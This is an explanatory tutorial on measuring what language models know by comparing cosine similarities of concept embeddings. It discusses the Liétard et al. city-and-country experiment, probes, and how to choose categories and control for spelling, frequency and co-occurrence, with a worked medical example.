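# Testing what a language model knows by comparing the similarity of its concept embeddings

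## What the test measures and the terms it uses

A concept embedding is the list of numbers that a language model holds for a concept, such as *cherry*. Testers measure how similar these lists are to test whether the model has learned how the things in a domain belong together. If the embedding for *cherry* is, on average, more similar to those for *strawberry* and other fruits than to those for *keyboard* and other computer parts, testers take the difference as evidence that the model has learned something about fruits and computers.

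A vector is a list of numbers, and an embedding is a vector that stands for a word, a name or a longer text. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, applied the test to city names, with the country as the category. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the vectors and in deciding what "knows" means, because people use the word in at least four senses.

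### From text to vectors

A language model, in the narrower technical sense, is a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, though in everyday use the term means a chatbot. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a good model gives *all* a high probability and *of* a low one after "so long and thanks for". The model's unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Common English words are mostly one token each. Words in other languages are split more, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words. Rare names can be split too, so a city's name sometimes has several vectors, which the tester has to combine.

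Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first looks up each token's row of numbers in a large table, the embedding matrix. This row is the token's input vector, and it is the same in every sentence. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

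Each layer works on the vector in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens in the text, giving more weight to some than to others. A feedforward step then transforms the vector at that one position, without regard to its neighbours. Neither step overwrites what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the process as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling, it is:

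vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feedforward output

A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. The hidden state at layer 20 is the input vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added to it.

A hidden state depends on the context, but only on the part the model can use at that point. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "too wide". *It* means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. Most of today's models work from left to right, so the hidden state of *it* depends only on the tokens up to that point and is identical in both sentences. BERT, an older model, uses the words on both sides, so its hidden states for *it* can differ. In a left-to-right model, then, whatever the tester writes after a city's name has no effect on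 the vector for that name.

After the last layer, the model uses a table of output vectors to turn a hidden state into a prediction. The table has one vector, called an unembedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the hidden state with each unembedding, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, saves parameters by reusing its input vectors as unembeddings, as Thomas (2025) describes in *llm from scratch 15 from context vectors to logits*. If a model keeps the two tables separate, a tester can use a word's input vector, its unembedding, or one of its hidden states, which vary by layer and context, and these choices may give different results.

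### Static embeddings and text-embedding models

Two older, simpler methods, Word2Vec (Google, 2013) and GloVe (Stanford, 2014), give each word one fixed vector, called a static embedding, based on the words that occur around it in a large body of text. *Mouse* has the same static embedding in a sentence about cheese as in one about a laptop. A language model's input vectors are similar, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article *Distributional Semantics* compares them to the older word embeddings, but a language model then processes them through its layers.

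Search tools often use a dedicated text-embedding model, a different kind of network that takes in a sentence or a whole document and returns one vector for it. Developers typically train it on pairs of texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If it gives *cherry* and *strawberry* similar vectors, that is partly what the training aimed for. In a model trained only to predict the next token, similarity between vectors is a by-product of learning to predict. A result for a company's text-embedding model also does not apply to the company's chatbot, which is a different network with different vectors.

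### Cosine similarity and the similarity gap

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the vectors number by number and sums the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. For example, the dot product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 12 + 12 = 24, and each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Their cosine is therefore 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. The cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles both its length and its dot product with (4, 3), so the cosine is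 still 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the formula is the same.

From the cosines the tester computes the similarity gap:

similarity gap = mean cosine of pairs within a category − mean cosine of pairs across categories

A small case shows how it works. In a chapter of the 2025 draft on embeddings, Jurafsky and Martin list how often six words, among them *computer*, *data*, *pie* and *sugar*, occur near *cherry*, *strawberry*, *digital* and *information* in Wikipedia. *Pie* turns up near *cherry* 442 times and near *digital* 5 times. If each word's six counts serve as its vector, the cosines are these:

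| | strawberry | digital | information |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 0.969 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| strawberry | | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| digital | | | 0.996 |

The words fall into two categories, fruits and computing words. The two pairs within a category have an average similarity of 0.98, and the four pairs across categories average 0.01, so the gap is 0.97. This gap is unrealistically large because Jurafsky and Martin picked the six columns by hand to make the contrast plain. Gaps in language models are far smaller, partly because the vectors are spread unevenly over directions. This unevenness, called anisotropy, can make even unrelated words look similar.

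### Why text should bring related words together

The contrast in those counts comes entirely from which words appear near which, with no added information about fruit. Linguists had an explanation for this long before there were language models. In the 1950s, Joos, Harris and Firth observed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. For example, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* both appear near words like *eye* and *examined*. A reader can also use a word's surroundings to guess its meaning. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, someone who has never met the word *ongchoi* reads that it is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. They will guess correctly that *ongchoi*, which is another name for water spinach, is a leafy green.

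Training a language model to predict text probably also gives related words similar vectors, although next-token training does not directly reward similarity. For example, *hard* and *difficult* can both describe a decision or a steep climb. A model that gives the two words similar vectors can apply what it learned from sentences with one to sentences with the other, which improves its predictions.

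But words can often occur together in text without having similar meanings, as "coffee" and "cup" do. Liétard and colleagues mention Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but often appear together because a bridge connects them. If the categories are countries, this co-occurrence raises the similarity of an across-category pair and so shrinks the gap. Other associations can widen the gap, so the result may reflect something other than the category the tester had in mind.

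### Trained probes and direct questions

Researchers have two more common ways to find out what a model has learned about a domain. One is the trained probe, a small model that they fit to predict some property from embeddings. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a prediction. Researchers adjust the weights on examples with known answers, then measure how well the probe does on new ones. Liétard and colleagues also used probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude.

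The absence of a similarity gap does not show that the vectors lack a distinction between categories, because a probe can give weight to the few numbers that matter and ignore the rest, which cosine similarity cannot do. Suppose that two fruits have the vectors (5, 0, 1) and (0, 5, 1), and two computer parts have (5, 0, −1) and (0, 5, −1). The sign of the last number separates the categories, and a linear probe could pick it up. But the cosine between the two fruits is only 1/26, or 0.04, while the cosine between (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1), a fruit and a computer part, is 24/26, or 0.92. Over all six pairs, the similarity gap is about −0.40.

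The same flexibility makes probes more likely to mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. The standard check is to fit the same probe to random labels and see how much its accuracy drops. The similarity test avoids this problem because it fits no weights.

The other way is to ask the model questions. Questions work as prompts because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most probable next word is *Charles*, then *Darwin*. Many researchers use fill-in sentences instead. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) discusses a criterion from Petroni and colleagues under which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The weakness of this criterion is that models can give inconsistent completions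 when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.

### Four senses of "knows"

The similarity gap, the probe and the question each give some reason to say that a model "knows" cherries are fruits, but they support different claims. *Defining Knowledge* observes that researchers have used the word "somewhat haphazardly". Saying that a model "knows" something can mean at least four different things.

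| Claim | What it means for cherries | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The vectors of fruits, as a group, differ from those of other things | A similarity gap; a probe's success |
| It can be read out | Some procedure can tell from the vector of a new word whether it names a fruit | A probe's accuracy on new words |
| The model uses it | The information affects the model's output | Changes to the vector that change the output |
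| The model can state it | The model gives the right answer when someone asks | Questions and fill-in sentences |

A similarity gap is direct evidence only that a distinction is present in the embeddings. The gap is a difference between averages, so it can exist even when individual words are hard to classify. Suppose fruits have a mean cosine similarity of 0.60 with each other and 0.55 with computer parts, but single pairs range from 0.4 to 0.8 in both groups. One comparison then gives almost no information about whether a new word is a fruit.

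Recovering information from a model's vectors with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image models that count objects. At the final layer, probes could recover the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the model's predictions. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors changed the predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a single probe relied on. Removing the features that the model also used flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number that only the probe used.

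Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of positive evidence of use in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. For facts such as which instrument a musician plays, they derived a linear formula from the model that leads from the hidden state of the name to the instrument. They then used the formula in reverse to work out how to alter the hidden state of *Miles Davis* so that the answer should become *guitar* instead of *trumpet*, and made that change inside the model. If the model's prediction changes accordingly, the information in the vector affects the output. Of the 47 relations they tried, 48% had a formula that worked for most of the subjects.

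The failures of linear methods also help distinguish what a model can state from what a simple read-out can find in its hidden states. GPT-J, the main model in the study, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers from the companies' hidden states.

The reverse happens too. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They measured how often each model's own probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one, and how often a linear probe on the hidden states did. The probe did better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The models were small, with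 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the probe's relative advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

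## The original experiment with cities and countries

Liétard and colleagues presented their study in November 2021 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of neural networks for language. Comparing city vectors was only a small part of it. They mainly asked whether the overall arrangement of the vectors matches the map of the world, so they also trained probes for location, population and shared borders. The models date from 2013 to 2019 and the results are dated, but the procedure is still a good template.

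### The procedure

The cities came from a database by the company MaxMind that gives each city's country, coordinates and population. Liétard and colleagues kept the 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. For the probes, they also used 249 countries and territories, taking the geographic centre of each as its location and using population figures from the United Nations.

They tested five language models. BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, each come in a base version (12 layers, 768 numbers per vector) and a large version (24 layers, 1,024 numbers). The fifth model, GPT-2, works from left to right. For comparison they took Word2Vec's static embeddings, which have 300 numbers each. For the language models, the similarity test went like this:

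1. Put each city's name in place of X in three sentences: "He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X".
2. Run the sentences through the model and average the hidden states of the name over the last four layers.
3. If the model splits the name into several tokens, average their vectors.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of cities.
5. Compute the similarity gap, with countries as the categories.

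With 3,527 cities, step 4 produces 3,527 × 3,526 / 2 = 6,218,101 pairs. Word2Vec's static embeddings need no sentences.

Liétard and colleagues don't explain how they combined the vectors from the three sentences or how they handled city names missing from Word2Vec's vocabulary, so anyone who repeats the test has to decide both.

Step 3 affects most of the cities. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, also took cities of more than 100,000 people from MaxMind and looked for their names in BERT-base's vocabulary. They found 39% of the North American names and 27% of the European ones, but less than 6% of those from other continents. The vectors for most cities are therefore averages over fragments of the name. Cities in the same country often share fragments, such as *San* or *zhou*, so part of a similarity gap may come from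 spelling.

### The similarity table

The mean cosine similarities were these, from the largest gap to the smallest:

| Model | Same country | Different countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| BERT-large | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

In every row, cities in the same country are more similar on average than cities in different countries, as Liétard and colleagues had expected. They concluded that the models "have learned to associate representations of cities in the same country".

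For GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large, that conclusion depends on a gap of 0.01. The means have only two decimals, so the true difference between GPT-2's 0.90 and 0.89 could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02. Liétard and colleagues report no significance test for the gaps. They also didn't repeat the analysis with the countries shuffled, although they ran this kind of control for each of their probes.

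If every pair counted equally, the within-country mean also gives countries with many cities far more weight. A country with n cities contributes n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Zhou and colleagues counted 92 Nigerian cities of this size, which would make 4,186 pairs, while a country with five has only 10. A model could do badly on dozens of countries with few cities without changing the mean much.

Word2Vec has by far the largest gap, but the gaps are not directly comparable. Different-country pairs in RoBERTa-large already have an average similarity of 0.93, which leaves little room for same-country pairs to score higher. Liétard and colleagues connect these high values with anisotropy.

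Model size has no consistent effect on the gap. The gap doubles from BERT to BERT-large but falls from 0.03 to 0.01 from RoBERTa to RoBERTa-large, so Liétard and colleagues drew no conclusion about size from this analysis.

### The three probe tasks

Liétard and colleagues fitted two kinds of probe to predict coordinates and population. One was a lasso, a linear probe with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. The other was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which can also pick up non-linear patterns. For borders, they used only the network. They trained each probe on a random 80% of the places and tested it on the rest. Because there were so few countries, they split the countries into five parts and used each part in turn as the test set.

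The controls come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which gave every word a random label, fixed across all its occurrences, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. In tests on parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got most of its real answers by memorising too.

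Liétard and colleagues adapted the idea by shuffling the correct answers among the places and refitting the probe, repeating this ten times. No city in their test set appears in the training set, so memorising doesn't help. Their control therefore gives the error expected by chance, when a probe has learned nothing useful about where places are.

**Coordinates.** The probe predicts latitude and longitude, and the error is the distance in kilometres between the predicted and the true position. The mean errors for cities were as follows:

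| Model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 km | 2,612 km |
| BERT | 3,780 km | 4,195 km |
| BERT-large | 3,077 km | 3,315 km |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 km | 4,613 km |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 km | 4,278 km |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 km | 3,876 km |
| Shuffled controls | 6,870 to 7,070 km | 7,825 to 8,057 km |

To put the results on one scale, Liétard and colleagues computed an error reduction:

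error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task)

For BERT-large with the linear probe, this is 1 − 3,077/6,911, or about 0.55. A value of 0 means the probe did no better than the control, and 1 means it made no error. All the models clearly beat their controls, but even the best mean error, 2,612 km, is about the distance from Paris to Moscow. The predictions were roughly accurate to the continent, but not much more precise.

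Error reductions for city populations ranged from 0.40 to 0.71, and with the neural network most were higher than those for coordinates. Liétard and colleagues took this as a sign that a single number is easier to learn than a position in two dimensions. The comparison is shaky because they squared the population errors but not the location errors, which they measured in kilometres. Halving every error gives a reduction of 0.5 without squaring and 0.75 with it. Taking square roots of the population errors lowers RoBERTa-large's reduction for cities from 0.707 to about 0.46, below its 0.517 for coordinates.

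Predictions of country populations were poor. The linear probe on Word2Vec did worse than its shuffled control, with an error reduction of −0.242. The root mean squared errors range from about 110 to 180 million people, which is more than most countries have.

In the border task, the probe receives the vectors of two countries and predicts whether they share a border. Accuracy ranged from 81% for GPT-2 to 87% for BERT-large, with Word2Vec at 85%. The controls scored between 49% and 52%.

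These high scores depend on which non-neighbours the probe had to reject. The control scored about 50%, so neighbours and non-neighbours were probably about equally common. Liétard and colleagues don't describe how they chose the non-neighbours. If they chose them at random, roughly four in five would be on different continents, and a probe that could only tell continents apart could score close to 90%.

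### Where the headline conclusions come from

Liétard and colleagues' main conclusions were that the models hold limited geographic information, that larger models hold more of it, and that the newer models are not significantly better than Word2Vec. All three conclusions rest mainly on the probes.

"Limited" refers to errors of thousands of kilometres and many millions of people. A cosine gap isn't measured in kilometres or people, so a reader can't judge from the similarity table whether the models' knowledge of geography is good or poor.

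The conclusion about model size depends on the probe results. Across coordinates, population and borders, the large version of a model did better than the base version in 17 of 18 comparisons. The cosines alone would not support the conclusion, because the similarity gap increased from base to large in one model family and decreased in the other.

Word2Vec would rank far ahead of every other model by raw gap, but it came second to BERT-large with the linear coordinate probe. The two rankings differ most clearly for RoBERTa-large. It ties with GPT-2 for the smallest gap, but a linear probe located cities more accurately from its vectors than from those of BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2.

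Later researchers also cite the study for its probe results. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, mention that the probes found limited information and that larger models did better. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, cites the finding that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were no better than Word2Vec at predicting city coordinates.

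Liétard and colleagues also suggest that the amount of training text matters, but their results for BERT and RoBERTa don't support the idea that more text helps. Although they describe the two models as trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles, *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, lists over 160 GB of text from five sources, ten times the 16 GB used for BERT. Yet RoBERTa has a lower error reduction than the BERT model of the same size in all eight coordinate comparisons. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that extra text is useless.

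Later studies have given more support to the effect of model size. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, found that coordinate probes improve consistently with model size in several families, including BERT and RoBERTa. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) suggest that the 2021 study's results were modest probably because its largest model had only 345 million parameters. Later, larger models yield much more accurate coordinates. Barenholtz found a median error of 758 km with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, though on a different set of places.

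### Local relations and a global map

Liétard and colleagues chose geography because they thought earlier probes had tested too little, covering only a single property, such as a word's part of speech, or a local relation, such as whether Daniel Kehlmann is a writer. A local relation concerns one item or one pair, and a tester can check it without looking at anything else. "Lyon is in the same country as Paris" and "France borders Spain" are both local.

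A map is a stronger requirement, because all the positions have to fit together. The paper's title comes from the idea that someone who knows where Paris and Berlin are on a map can also work out the way to Rome. If a linear probe could turn the vectors into accurate coordinates, the layout of the vectors would resemble the layout of the places. Such a match between two structures is called an isomorphism.

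The same-country gap tests only a local relation. It sorts pairs into two groups and averages each, and the different-country group treats France and Spain exactly like France and Japan. Suppose two models both give same-country pairs a mean cosine of 0.8, each country has the same number of cities, and the different-country pairs look like this:

| Pair of countries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
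| France and Spain | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| France and Japan | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Spain and Japan | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Model A places neighbouring countries closest together, while model B places France next to Japan. The different-country mean is 0.4 in both, so both have a gap of 0.4. Shuffling all the countries in this way would not change the gap.

The border task also tests a local relation. All the models scored above 80% on it, including GPT-2, whose vectors gave the worst city coordinates. Liétard and colleagues use this result to show how little a local test can reveal, and they argue that researchers should also test global relations, which a model can fail more easily.

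Gurnee and Tegmark's own coordinate probe for cities is not a pure test of a global map, though. As they point out, a probe can learn where each country lies from the training examples, then place a new city using only the country encoded in its vector. For the places Barenholtz studied, guessing the average position of the correct country accounts for 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% in longitude.

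The country version of the task is harder to pass this way because each test country is new to the probe, though information about the continent or region could still help. The errors were larger than with cities for every model and both probes, from 3,603 to 5,658 km, but the probes also had only about 200 countries to learn from, compared with some 2,800 cities.

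## Choosing the concepts and the pairs to compare

A tester has to narrow a broad question, such as whether the model knows medicine, to one distinction, such as heart disease versus lung disease. The test then needs a list of concept names, a category label for each name, and a rule for which pairs to average. The pairing rule matters most, because the same vectors can give a large or tiny gap in average similarity between related and unrelated pairs, depending on which pairs the tester counts as unrelated.

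### From a question to a labelled list

The category labels have to come from outside the model. If a tester asks the model to sort the diseases, or finds vectors that lie close together and names the groups afterwards, similarity will almost certainly be higher within groups than between them. Sorting by hand is good enough for everyday categories. *ExpertLens* (2025), a study of features inside language models, lists ten categories of four words each, including organs (*heart, kidney, lung, brain*) and vegetables (*carrot, potato, pumpkin, corn*). Forty words make 780 pairs, 60 within a category and 720 between categories.

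For larger lists, using an existing classification saves work and keeps the tester's own expectations out of the selection. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) merged two public databases, DBpedia and Wikidata, into a tree of 446 concepts that covers 45 million people, places and things. The tree still needed editing by hand. DBpedia files *person* under *animal*, which is biologically reasonable but inconvenient in practice, so the researchers moved *person* to the top level.

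*BioLORD-2023* (Remy, Demuynck and Demeester, 2023) describes two medical classifications. The UMLS pools over 3.7 million concepts from more than 200 vocabularies and isn't consistent throughout. SNOMED CT has about 358,000 concepts and a stricter logical structure. A third classification, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), sorts diseases into chapters, mostly by organ system. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) takes its labels from the ICD codes that expert coders had assigned to clinical notes, and groups them into 17 chapters. The 11 models in the study had no part in the labelling.

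Classifications also group concepts for purposes other than measuring similarity. ICD-10, the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, puts stroke under diseases of the circulation and lung cancer under tumours. A model that placed stroke near epilepsy and lung cancer near emphysema would score badly against these labels, although both placements make sense. It is best to read through the list and remove such cases before computing any cosines.

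The category labels can also fail to be independent of the model's training. Remy and colleagues trained their model to give each UMLS concept's name a vector close to that of its definition, and they wrote some of the definitions from UMLS relations. If a tester then took category labels from the UMLS, a gap in similarity between same-category and different-category pairs would mostly show that the training had worked.

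To choose the members of each category, Peng and colleagues took the 50 entities mentioned most often in Wikipedia for each of 174 concepts. This excludes names that are rare in the model's training data, but the result then covers only well-known members. Using the same number of members in each category also keeps a large category from dominating the average, as countries with many cities could in the original experiment.

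### Easy and hard contrasts

Suppose each within-category pair is two heart diseases and each across-category pair is a heart disease and a city. A model that gives diseases different vectors from cities would then score higher similarity within the category, and so pass, even if it had no information about organs. To test for that information, the tester has to build each across-category pair from a heart disease and a disease of another organ.

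Peng and colleagues combined hard and easy comparisons in one task. The model is given an entity and has to pick the one of the same kind from 21 candidates. Five of the 20 wrong candidates are hard because they belong to a neighbouring concept, such as a bird when the entity is a mammal. The other 15 are easy, such as a country. Each candidate is scored by the probability the model gives to a sentence containing both names, not by cosine similarity.

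Peng and colleagues then measured how high the wrong candidates ranked, using the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank and is therefore higher when candidates are nearer the top. BERT's was 25.1% for hard candidates and 15.7% for easy ones, and GPT-2's was 21.1% and 17.0%. A random order of 20 candidates would give about 18% for both. All six models ranked the hard candidates higher, so they confused neighbouring concepts more than distant ones. BERT chose the right entity 20.3% of the time, while people did so 79.5% of the time. These models are small and old, and current ones may do much better, but the difference between hard and easy candidates is a good reason to report their results separately.

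### Nested categories

A tester can also use several contrasts at once. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine concepts in their own words: *plant, flower, rose*; *clothing, jacket, blazer*; and *game, board game, chess*. They deleted the opening words of each definition ("A plant is"), which contained the name of the concept, and turned the rest into a vector with a text-embedding model. The mean cosines for *rose* included these:

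| Definitions compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| *Rose* and *rose*, by different people | 0.692 |
| *Rose* and *flower* | 0.596 |
| *Rose* and *jacket* | 0.330 |

The gap is 0.692 − 0.330 = 0.362 with *jacket* as the contrast. Replacing *jacket* with *flower* reduces the gap to 0.096, about a quarter as much, without changing the vectors for *rose*.

Durstewitz and Buehler registered three criteria before collecting any data. First, definitions of one concept should be more similar to each other than to definitions from another domain. Second, they should be more similar to each other than to definitions of other concepts in their own domain. Third, two concepts from one domain should be more similar than two from different domains. The results met all three. The study examined how people's definitions vary, so it can't show what a language model has learned about roses. Many definitions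 of a rose probably also contain the word *flower*, which would by itself make the two concepts more similar. But the three-level design works just as well for a model's own vectors.

For cities, the levels could be same country, same continent but different country, and different continents. Lyon would go with Marseille at the first level, Madrid at the second and Osaka at the third. The tester then computes two gaps:

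country step = mean cosine for the same country − mean cosine for the same continent but different countries

continent step = mean cosine for the same continent but different countries − mean cosine for different continents

Same-country pairs can have a higher mean cosine than different-country pairs even when the cosines don't distinguish countries within a continent. Suppose the mean cosine is 0.60 for pairs from the same country, 0.60 for pairs from different countries on the same continent, and 0.50 for pairs from different continents. If three quarters of the different-country pairs cross continents, the mean for all different-country pairs is 0.525 and the similarity gap is 0.075.

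The continent step also differs between the two invented models at the end of the previous section, even though both have a gap of 0.4. It is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for model A, where France is close to Spain, and 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 for model B, where France is close to Japan.

### What a name gives away

Even with a hard contrast, the names may reveal the category, most obviously through their spelling. Diseases of one organ often share a Greek or Latin stem, and cities in one country often share fragments such as *San*.

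Schulz and Juric (2020), in *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?*, designed test pairs to separate similarity in meaning from similarity in spelling. They measured spelling similarity by edit distance, the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. They took pairs of synonyms from SNOMED CT and split them into easy ones with similar spellings, such as *sacrum sprain* and *sacral sprain*, and hard ones with different spellings, such as *malaria* and *paludism*. For the unrelated pairs, they matched each term with either a random term or the most similarly spelled term that had a different meaning.

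In the hard set that pairs official names with their synonyms, the synonyms average 19.6 edits from the official name and the look-alikes 7.9, so choosing the closer spelling tends to give the wrong answer. Three doctors who judged a sample of the pairs found the look-alikes no harder than the random ones.

A tester can borrow this by matching each within-category pair with an across-category pair that has about the same overlap in spelling. A simpler check is a string-overlap baseline, which repeats the whole analysis with a measure of spelling in place of the cosine:

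string similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer name

*Sacrum sprain* and *sacral sprain* have a spelling similarity of 1 − 2/13 = 0.85. *Malaria* and *paludism*, two names for the same disease, score 0.38, slightly less than *bronchitis* and *gastritis*, which affect different organs and score 0.40. If the categories show a clear gap on this measure, spelling may also explain part of the gap in their cosines. *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (Patzelt, 2024) found that transformer models beat string matching at linking German patients' phrases to medical concepts. Embeddings can therefore do better than spelling, but the tester has to show that they do so for the list being tested.

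Official descriptions make the problem worse because they repeat standard phrases such as "malignant neoplasm of". In *Revealing Interconnections between Diseases*, Ermilova, Kornilov and colleagues (2025) computed cosines between the descriptions of ICD-10 categories, which average five words. With a general BERT model and a text-embedding model, the similarities were uniformly high, averaging about 0.8. They attributed this to shared terminology within chapters, but that can't fully explain it, because pairs from different chapters also scored high. Anisotropy probably contributes too. Ermilova and colleagues also tested Med-BERT, whose input is only sequences of diagnosis codes from patient records, not disease names. Its vectors formed the clearest groups by chapter, so that grouping can't come from the wording of the names.

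A name's language of origin is harder to spot than a shared stem. French cities mostly have French names, so an apparent effect of country may be an effect of language. To separate the two, the test can include cities that share a country with one city and a language with another. Lausanne, for example, is in the same country as Zurich but shares a language with Lyon, and it is between 160 and 175 km from both. If the same-country pair has the more similar embeddings in many comparisons of this kind, language alone can't explain the result.

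Word frequency can shift cosines regardless of what the words mean, so a category of famous names and one of obscure names are a poor match. A tester can count each name in a large public text, such as Wikipedia, and draw every category from the same frequency bands. *A Word Pair Dataset for Semantic Similarity and Relatedness* (Yum, Lee and colleagues, 2021) partly applied this approach to Korean medicine, taking the 10,000 most frequent nouns in a collection of textbooks, news and research articles and keeping the 1,214 that were medical terms.

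Ambiguous names make the categories less distinct. *ExpertLens* lists *tank* under vehicles, though a tank can also hold water. The easiest remedy is to replace such words, but the tester can instead add context that settles the meaning. In a left-to-right model, that context has to come before the name. It also has to be the same for every category, because writing "the disease" before diseases and "the city" before cities would itself make the two groups' embeddings less similar.

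Finally, two names may have similar vectors because they often appear together, like Copenhagen and Malmö. Peng and colleagues used GloVe to remove such cases, because its static embeddings hold a lot of information about co-occurrence but, according to earlier work they cite, little about which things are of the same kind. They dropped every question in which GloVe rated the right answer closer than the wrong ones. In one example, a model is given *Inter Milan* and must choose *Pohang Steelers*, another football club, over *Milan*, which occurs with *Inter Milan* far more often. The filter left 9,487 questions.

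Filtering out the questions that GloVe answers correctly makes the task deliberately difficult, and the scores are hard to interpret as a measure of how much a model knows. GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so the filter probably removes some questions that a model could answer from real knowledge of categories. GloVe would fail almost all the remaining questions, so a fair comparison with a static baseline needs the unfiltered list.

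When measuring a similarity gap, it is cleaner to count how often two names occur in the same paragraph and drop every pair whose count exceeds a cut-off, whether the names belong to the same category or different ones. Dropping only the same-category pairs would artificially lower the gap.

### A worked example in medicine

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model groups diseases by organ system. ICD-10 supplies the labels, and a first list might look like this:

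| ICD-10 chapter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Circulatory | *angina, atherosclerosis, cardiomyopathy, phlebitis* |
| Respiratory | *asthma, bronchitis, emphysema, pneumonia* |
| Digestive | *cirrhosis, dyspepsia, gallstones, gastritis* |

The 12 terms make 66 pairs, 18 within a chapter and 48 across chapters. Adding Lyon, Osaka, Nairobi and Quito gives another 48 pairs of a disease and a city, as an easy contrast. The tester reports the mean similarity of each group. The difference between the within-chapter and across-chapter means tests whether the embeddings reflect organ systems. The difference between the across-chapter and disease-city means shows only whether the embeddings separate diseases from cities.

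Each chapter has exactly one term in *-itis*, so the three pairs that share this ending all fall across chapters. If the ending has any effect, it makes the gap smaller. Other plausible choices would have caused trouble:

| Pair | Problem | Likely effect on the gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cardiomyopathy* and *endocarditis* | Same chapter, and both contain *cardi* | Raises it | Use *phlebitis* for *endocarditis* |
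| *Pneumonia* and *pneumothorax* | Same chapter, same stem | Raises it | Keep only one |
| *Angina* and *stroke* | Same chapter, but *stroke* has other meanings | Lowers it | Leave out *stroke* |
| *Emphysema* and *pulmonary embolism* | Both affect the lungs, but ICD-10 files the embolism under circulation | Lowers it | Leave out the embolism |
| *Heart failure* and *pulmonary oedema* | Different chapters, but one often causes the other | Lowers it | Drop the pair |

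Twelve terms are enough to show the method but too few for a firm result. Each term appears in three of its chapter's six within-category pairs, so one unusual vector can change the chapter's mean considerably.

### Clinical pairs that doctors have rated

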